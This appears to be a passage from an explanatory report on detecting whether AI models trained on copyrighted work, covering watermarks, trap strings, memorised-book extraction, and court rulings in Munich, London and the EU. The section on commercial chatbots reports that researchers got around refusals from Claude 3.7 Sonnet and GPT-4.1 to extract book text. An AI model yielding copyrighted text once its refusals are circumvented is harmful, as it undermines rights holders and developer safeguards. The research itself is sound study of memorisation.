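GPT-4o's paraphrases left the strongest trace because they kept the most wording, about 29 of the passage's four-token sequences, compared with 8 for Llama. Replacing 15 tokens with random words, which garbles the meaning, still left a trace of 0.43, more than any paraphrase. The models seem to remember wording much more than meaning, though Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

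This applies to ordinary articles as well as traps. The reposted flood article with one word in 20 changed usually gets past deduplication. A model that trains on several such reposts may memorize the article almost as well as if the copies were identical, which would strengthen the newspaper's evidence.

Many near-copies of passages remain in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, even though its makers removed near-duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each and estimated, from a scan of 5% of the data, that each had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits. Deleting repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. They suggest that owners could use this to design marks that survive deduplication, but they did not test such marks in a full training run.

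### Watermarks in generated text

A statistical watermark runs through the whole text. When a language model writes, several next words are often equally suitable, and the watermark uses a secret key to choose among them. In one common scheme, the key and the preceding words select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours those words. Ordinary text of 200 words contains about 50 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a text with 90 almost certainly carries the mark.

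A model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark, an effect researchers call radioactivity. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues had one model write 100,000 watermarked questions and answers, then fine-tuned another on mixtures with different shares of marked text. They tested the second model by counting how often it preferred the words the watermark favours. The table shows the probability of getting such a strong result by chance.

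| What the tester has | Model with open parameters | Model that returns only text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The marked text used in training | below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
| Other text with the same mark | below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | below 10⁻⁵ only with about 10% marked or more |

These probabilities are valid only if the tester counts each combination of words once. When Sander and colleagues counted repeats, the test wrongly found the mark in clean models with near certainty. In a test with 10% marked text, fine-tuning the model again on human-written text weakened the evidence, raising the probability from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models can learn to write watermarked text themselves, but stop doing so after fine-tuning on normal text.

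Interest in the effect has grown because AI companies want to know whether competitors train on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three different watermarks passed into the trained model when its parameters were open to inspection. For models that return only text, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, adapted the rank test by drawing secret keys at random instead of strings:

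1. Have the original model answer a set of questions under its real key, and again under 999 other keys that it has never used in public.
2. Ask the suspect model similar questions.
3. Convert each set of answers into a gradient, which is the adjustment to a small separate model's parameters that would make those answers more likely.
4. Remove the parts of these gradients that unmarked models also share, such as those that come from the subject matter.
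5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's. If the real key comes first, *p* is 1/1,000.

They tested 1,200 models trained on watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new method detected 79% of them when the key used one preceding token and 45% when it used three. Sander and colleagues' method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Using more preceding tokens makes a mark harder to pass on to a model because each combination of tokens recurs less often in the training text.

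With three preceding tokens, detection was no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples carried the mark, and it exceeded 90% only when three quarters were marked. Further training on unmarked reasoning examples reduced detection almost to chance, even with one preceding token, but a test with access to the parameters still found the mark in most of the models.

A newspaper's share of the training data would be much smaller. A million articles of 700 tokens each would make up less than 0.02% of a training set of 4 trillion tokens. The newspaper has the exact text, which puts it in the more favourable row of Sander and colleagues' results, but their smallest marked share was 1%, and they trained their model for three passes over the data.

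Statistical watermarks also cover only what a model writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act, and that text Claude has only proofread contains little or no mark. The mark does not identify the user. If a newspaper published articles written by Claude and the mark later appeared in another company's model, this would suggest that the company had trained on Claude's output, but not that it had used the newspaper.

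Authors can mark their writing through their choice of synonyms. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in each sentence with even rarer synonyms and reports better detection in fine-tuned models than earlier marks. But Sander and colleagues found that some earlier synonym methods gave false positives, indicating training that had not taken place. An author can avoid this by choosing the synonyms at random. An article with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 possible versions. If the author publishes one and keeps the other 1,023 private, the rank test applies.

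### Radioactive images

The term radioactivity comes from 2020 work on images by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues, who wanted to detect whether somebody had trained a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, on their pictures. For each category, they chose a random direction in which to shift the list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. They then changed the pixels of every picture in that category, too slightly for a person to notice, to shift its numbers in that direction.

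A classifier trained on the marked pictures learns to treat the mark's direction as a sign of the category, and its parameters shift toward that direction. The owner measures how closely they align and calculates the probability that a random direction would align as well by chance. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that probability was below 1 in 10,000 when 1% of the training pictures were marked. The mark also survived the random cropping and flipping that developers apply during training.

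A press photographer would find this harder to use because her pictures make up far less than 1% of a large collection, and image generators usually learn from captions instead of fixed categories. Shilov and colleagues list later methods, such as data isotopes, that need less access to the model or less control over the labels. If the travel blog's software shrinks her photograph to a thumbnail, it probably discards much of the faint pattern in the pixels.

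### What happens to a mark when someone copies the work

The studies mostly put marked content directly into the training data. The table compares how well the marks survive ordinary copying. Entries without figures are mostly inferred from how each mark works.

| Mark | Excerpt or crop | New file or format | Deduplication | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trap or string hidden in a page | Usually lost | Lost if someone copies only the visible text | Deletes long exact repeats | Probably lost as stray text |
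| Fuzzy trap | Pieces still count, if copied | Same as a hidden string | Usually survives | 0.13 to 0.34 of an exact copy, if the rewriting model keeps the trap |
| Lookalike letters | Stay in the quoted words | Survive copy and paste, lost in a scan | Survive | Lost |
| Random synonyms | Stay in the quoted words | Survive | Survive | Mostly lost |
| Statistical watermark | Survives, weaker in short passages | Survives | Survives | Weakens gradually |
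| Radioactive images | Survive moderate cropping | Probably weaken in thumbnails | Survive | Lost if a model redraws the picture |

Deduplication can defeat any of these marks if the developer has both a marked and an unmarked version of a work and keeps the unmarked one.

Watermarks in text can be fairly resistant to paraphrase. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model wrote text with three kinds of watermark, and the text was then paraphrased three times in a row. The AUC for recognising the marked text fell from above 0.99 to between 0.80 and 0.87. Summarising the text and expanding it again lowered the AUC for one kind to 0.60. These results are for detecting the mark in the text itself, and a model trained on that text would show a weaker trace. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces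 every word.

A hidden string is nearly useless for tracing the flood article through the aggregator, because a person who copies the article doesn't copy the string. For the same reason, the string can help prove that someone ignored the newspaper's robots.txt. If it shows up in a model, the developer most likely trained on the newspaper's own page, or on an archived or scraped copy of its code. An ordinary membership test cannot distinguish that page from the aggregator's. A newspaper could also give each licensed partner a version with different synonyms, and use the rank test to identify which version reached the model.

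Owners cannot add marks to copies that are already circulating. A newspaper can add a string to its old article pages today, and later crawls will collect it, but Common Crawl's earlier snapshots will still contain the unmarked pages. The BLOOM result suggests an exception for publishers whose software has always printed a random identifier on each article. Such a publisher can generate identifiers it never used and compare them with the published ones. Each published identifier may occur only once in the training data, so the test would need to combine thousands of articles, and Wei and colleagues' result covers only strings that occur many times. A novelist whose book has circulated in pirated files for years has no such identifier and can mark only new editions.

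## Memorised output as evidence, and what courts have made of it

Owners whose work carries no hidden mark can try to make the model reproduce it, which researchers call extraction. The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 38 words). Most systems choose their words partly at random, so a single attempt is unreliable. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can instead multiply those of the 50 tokens to get the chance of an exact continuation. If every token has a probability of 90%, that chance is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, which is about one in 200 attempts.

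This standard is much harder to meet than a membership test's. In the invented example for those tests, the flood article had an average log-probability of −2.9 per token after training. At that average, the chance of the model generating a given 50-token passage from it is e^−145, or about 10⁻⁶³. Training can therefore leave a detectable trace of an article that the model would almost certainly never reproduce.

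### How the measure changes the result

One different word is enough to fail the exact test, so researchers who look for whole chapters or books use a looser measure. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, compute what they call near-verbatim recall:

1. Find the runs of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs separated by at most two words, then drop anything shorter than 20 words.
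3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then drop anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words that are left by the length of the book.

The table applies this measure and two others to things a model might write when someone asks it for the 500-word flood article.

| Output | Exact 50-token test | Near-verbatim recall | Similar in meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
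| The article, word for word | Passes | 100% | Yes |
| One word in 20 changed | Fails | 95% | Yes |
| Every fifth word changed | Fails | 80% | Yes |
| Three adjacent words in every 15 changed | Fails | 0% | Yes |
| A paraphrase | Fails | 0% | Yes |
| The rival newspaper's own report | Fails | 0% | Yes |

Changing every fifth word of the article and changing three adjacent words in every 15 both alter 20% of it, but the first version scores 80% and the second scores 0%. In the second, the three-word gaps are too wide for the first joining step, and the 12-word runs between them are too short to be kept on their own. A perfect 90-word quotation would also score 0%.

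Ahmed and colleagues chose strict rules so that a chance resemblance would not count as extraction. A low extraction score is therefore weak evidence that the output is lawful. When they asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote new sentences that kept characters and plot elements from the novel, and it scored exactly 0%. Copyright in a novel can cover more than its exact sentences, so a court might still find copying in that output.

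### Books from open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with publicly downloadable parameters on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. Half of the 200 were a random sample, and the other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

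The team moved through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated the chance of an exact continuation for each. They counted a passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token over the 50 tokens. Coverage, the final score, is the share of the book that lies inside at least one extracted continuation.

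Raising the threshold lowers the coverage considerably, even for the same book and model:

| Book and model | Chance of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| First *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Prompt length also affects measured memorisation. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Opposing experts could each pick a reasonable setting and give a court very different numbers.

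Most of the books had coverage below 2%, even in the largest Llama models. An average over random passages hides the exceptions. It was about 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, although that model had memorised practically all of *1984*. The same model reproduced the first *Harry Potter* book almost perfectly when the team prompted it with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", scoring 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

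Two controls support the claim that these matches come from training. Cooper and colleagues ran Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training ended. In the example they describe in detail, no passage apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations had more than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being reproduced. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

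### Books from commercial systems

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they usually hide the probabilities, and their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books on four such systems in August and September 2025. They supplied only the first sentence or so of a book and asked repeatedly for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to get around refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The table gives the best single run for the first *Harry Potter* book.

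| System | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the settings differed between them. Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, far more than chance could explain. For most of the other copyrighted books, recall was 10% or less. Extraction failed on all four systems for one book from Books3 and, as expected, for a novel published on 31 July 2025, which none of them could have trained on. Developers have since released newer models, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

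Whether a tester had to get around refusals matters for some legal questions. Cooper and colleagues argue that the case against a developer for infringing outputs is stronger when simple prompts produce them, and weaker when the user made hundreds or thousands of attempts. Getting around refusals matters much less when the question is whether the text was in the training data, as long as the tester never put the missing text into a prompt.

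### Images

To test an image generator for memorisation, researchers give it the caption of a training picture, generate many images and compare each one with the original. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, generating 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. Using a strict pixel comparison, they found that the model had closely copied 94 of these pictures, or about one in 3,700. Most of the 94 occurred at least 100 times in the training data.

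Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues reported a much higher rate at around the same time. About 1.9% of the images they generated from randomly chosen captions scored at least 0.5 on SSCD, the copy-detection embedding, against some picture in a 12-million-image part of the training data. This cut-off is much looser than the 0.75 that SSCD's developers recommend, and it catches pairs that share only an object or a background. Somepalli and colleagues also compared each generated image with millions of pictures, whereas Carlini and colleagues checked whether a particular picture came back from its own caption.

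The visual equivalent of near-verbatim text is a training picture reproduced with some parts altered. Ryan Webster, who repeated the Carlini experiment with far less computing, found that models sometimes reproduce a picture except for certain areas, which vary from one attempt to the next. A tester has to mask those areas before comparing the pictures, or the match looks weaker than it is.

These tests are all poorly suited to a press photograph that a few blogs have reposted. Even if the generator draws a similar boat on a similar river, the tester still has to rule out that it learned the scene from the second photographer's picture.

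### What success and failure show

Failing to extract a work from a model provides almost no evidence that the developer did not use it. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which contains *Sandman Slim*, yet no model that Cooper and colleagues tested reproduced even 0.4% of that book. The software around a model can also cause a test to fail. Gemini's interface sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to a page about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted material. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that the model may still contain later chapters.

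Successful extraction is strong evidence that the text was in the training data but, like a membership test, it does not show whether the developer used the restricted page, a licensed copy or a quotation. If Phi 4's developers had been accused of training on Coates's book, the four quotations would have looked incriminating, even though other websites and books contain the same lines.

Works that are easiest to extract also tend to have the most possible sources, because repetition is a main cause of memorisation. An article with only two or three copies would have fewer sources to dispute, but the model is unlikely to reproduce it.

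A summary is weaker evidence still. The facts may come from another newspaper's report, and many chatbots now search the web while answering, so the article may never have been in the training data. A tester should turn off web search, or use an interface without it, and include some control articles published after the model's training ended. If the model continues those just as well, something other than memorisation explains the output.

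### Munich and London

Rights holders won their most important case so far in Munich on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the German music-rights society, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It concluded that the models contained copies. Ahmed and colleagues summarise the ruling as finding that both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright.

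The court also held that the EU exception for text and data mining does not cover memorization. This makes the opt-out less important, since on that reasoning an author who never reserved her rights can still object to a model that memorized her work. GEMA did not need to show which lyrics website OpenAI's crawler had visited, because it complained that the models reproduced the songs. A newspaper that wants to prove a breach of its robots.txt has to show that the crawler took the copy from its own site.

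OpenAI appealed, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, says the appeal was still pending at the end of July. On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled in GEMA's case against Suno, a company that generates music, over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying the works directly but admitted that it had used "Forever Young" during development, so GEMA didn't have to make part of the usual argument about what the output proves. Suno lost on most points, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*, but the judgment isn't final.

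The High Court in London reached a very different result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI on 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling against OpenAI. Some images from Stable Diffusion carried garbled versions of Getty's watermark, which is good evidence that the training data contained watermarked pictures. Stability accepted that it had used some of Getty's pictures, but a garbled watermark does not show which ones were used or where the training took place. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

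Getty was left with a narrow trade mark claim, on which it won in part, and an argument that the model was itself an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The judge rejected that argument because, in her view, the model's parameters do not store the pictures. She later allowed Getty to appeal on that point. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show judges the memorised lyrics, while Getty's argument did not depend on the model having memorised any particular picture.

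### The Like Company opinion

*Like Company v. Google* reached the EU's highest court with almost no evidence about training. The Hungarian publisher complained about answers Google's chatbot gave between June 2023 and May 2024, and its one example was the summary of the article about the singer and his dolphins. According to Rijo, the user had asked for a summary of the balatonkornyeke.hu article about the singer's plan to bring dolphins to the lake, so the request itself supplied the website, the singer and the plan.

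The chatbot invented a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep with a capacity of 1,000 cubic metres, though a pool with those dimensions could hold 1,875. One would expect this from a model that makes up plausible details rather than reproducing memorised text.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) accepts that Google trained the underlying model on large amounts of text from the public web, but calls it highly improbable that the alleged infringement came from copies made during training. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, called the reference to the court "factually murky". Hong reports for Courthouse News that a judge at the hearing asked Google whether it acknowledged the risk of memorization. Google's lawyer replied that statistical systems cannot completely rule this out, but that there was no evidence the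 model had reproduced specific articles.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar concluded that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained on Like Company's articles. He advised the court not to answer the questions about training, both for that reason and because the publisher relied only on the special right for press publishers. That right covers online uses, and he does not regard training as one. The court has not yet ruled.

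Szpunar was willing to presume that the chatbot had used the articles to answer users' questions. Treating this differently from training is reasonable, because a chatbot that searches the web will probably fetch an article when a user names it and its website. Training happened earlier, as a separate event. A publisher may think it very likely that a developer collected its freely accessible site, but that belief is based on what developers generally do, not on evidence about its own articles. Finding them in Common Crawl's archive would show that the developer could easily have obtained them, but not that it did.

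The opinion also makes some evidence other than the output relevant. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether an answer infringes depends partly on whether the chatbot got past an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, to reach the article. Server logs can show whether it did, which is impossible to tell from the text of an answer.

Academics disagree on whether training copies anything. In the Google-funded study *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue that training itself is not reproduction. Szpunar thinks it is, and that training therefore needs the mining exception.

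### American cases

Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in the two 2025 US rulings on language models both remarked that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction of their books. In one of the cases, *Kadrey v. Meta*, tests extracted no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. But Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. This memorization shows up with longer prompts. They conclude that class actions are poorly suited to memorization claims because the extent of memorization varies from book to book, even for the same author.

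News publishers have a harder task than novelists because articles consist largely of facts. Experts told Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* that these plaintiffs must show either that chatbots reuse their prose or that the practice dilutes the market for human journalism. A near-verbatim paragraph of the flood article would help show that a chatbot reused the prose, but a correct answer about how far the river rose would not.

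### Disclosure of training data

If developers published what they trained on, nobody would need to infer it from outputs. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama models named Books3 as a source, so authors knew where to look for their books. Meta said much less about the data for later versions. Developers have little reason to volunteer this information because disclosure can lead to lawsuits.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. The EU's AI Act also requires a summary, and the European Commission's template for it has large developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. In the flood example, the newspaper's domain would be missing from that list because the crawler obeyed the site's robots.txt. The aggregator might be too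 small to be listed, and even if it were, its name would not show which articles the developer had collected.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this mismatch between a policy's aims and the disclosures it requires a specification gap. They distinguish several levels of openness:

| What the developer provides | What the newspaper could learn |
| --- | --- |
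| A description of the data | That the developer used news websites |
| Answers to queries about single documents | Whether the flood article is in the data |
| Samples or parts of the data | Whether the article is in that part |
| All the data | Which copies are there, and perhaps their addresses |

Answering queries about single documents looks like the best compromise. The newspaper submits its article and gets a yes or no, while the developer keeps its collection secret. Shen and colleagues warn that membership is fuzzy when documents overlap, so the service would have to accept approximate matches, which are difficult to make when text has been edited or paraphrased. The newspaper would also have to trust the answer. A checker can test whether a developer used the data it disclosed, but it is much harder to confirm that the developer disclosed everything, because the checker would have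 to know what to look for.

In March 2026 the European Parliament called for a European register of every copyrighted work used in training that would also record whether the artist had opted out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). The register would give individual photographers the same information as large agencies. But a developer with billions of crawled pages does not have a list of the works in them, and making one would require matching the pages against a registry that doesn't yet exist.

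### Inspection in litigation

Courts can order a developer to open its records to the other side. These records are the most direct evidence available, because an expert who searches the training data can find an edited copy that no output test would reveal. If the developer kept the web addresses, the expert can also see where the copy came from, which matters to a newspaper complaining that a crawler ignored its robots.txt.

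Searching training data is slow and expensive, and a freelance photographer could not afford to do it for one picture. In November 2024 lawyers for the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* told a New York court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, and that some of their results had then disappeared from one of the machines OpenAI had provided. OpenAI disputed who was to blame.

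Evidence held by the other side is harder to obtain in Europe than in the United States, where parties exchange documents as a normal part of a lawsuit. Under EU rules, a claimant must first present reasonably available evidence for the claim and then specify the evidence the other side holds. A membership test on a thousand articles, or two paragraphs that a chatbot reproduced, might not prove the case but could persuade a judge to order a search, though Like Company had neither.

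### A presumption of use

Some lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a bill that French senators introduced in December 2025, a court would presume that a developer had used a work if some indication, either in how the developer built the system or in the system's output, made this plausible. The developer could rebut the presumption. In a 2025 draft report for the European Parliament, the German member Axel Voss proposed presuming use where a developer had not fully met its transparency duties.

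The main argument for a presumption is that the developer holds the records, so it can answer the question far more easily than the author can. A presumption would also reward developers who keep good logs.

Developers object that they would have to prove a negative about billions of documents. How fair this objection is depends on how well they can search their data. Suppose a judge considers it equally likely that the developer did or did not use the flood article. If the developer searches its data with a matcher that finds 90% of copies and finds nothing, the probability of use falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Now suppose the developer trained only on machine-rewritten pages and deleted the originals. Word matching found just 5% of machine paraphrases in the PAN competition, and at that rate an empty search lowers the probability only to about 49%. Without a provenance log, that developer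 could hardly clear itself, even if it had never used the article.

The threshold for triggering the presumption matters just as much. In the Like Company case, live search and invention explain the chatbot's summary of an article better than training does, though such a summary might look like a plausible indication of training. If it were enough to trigger the presumption, Google would have to disprove training whenever its chatbot discussed the news.

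The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch has introduced in the US Congress, would avoid much of this problem. Copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work could subpoena the relevant records, and a court would presume copying only if the developer failed to comply. The presumption would therefore not depend on any output test, but the records would have to be good enough to search.
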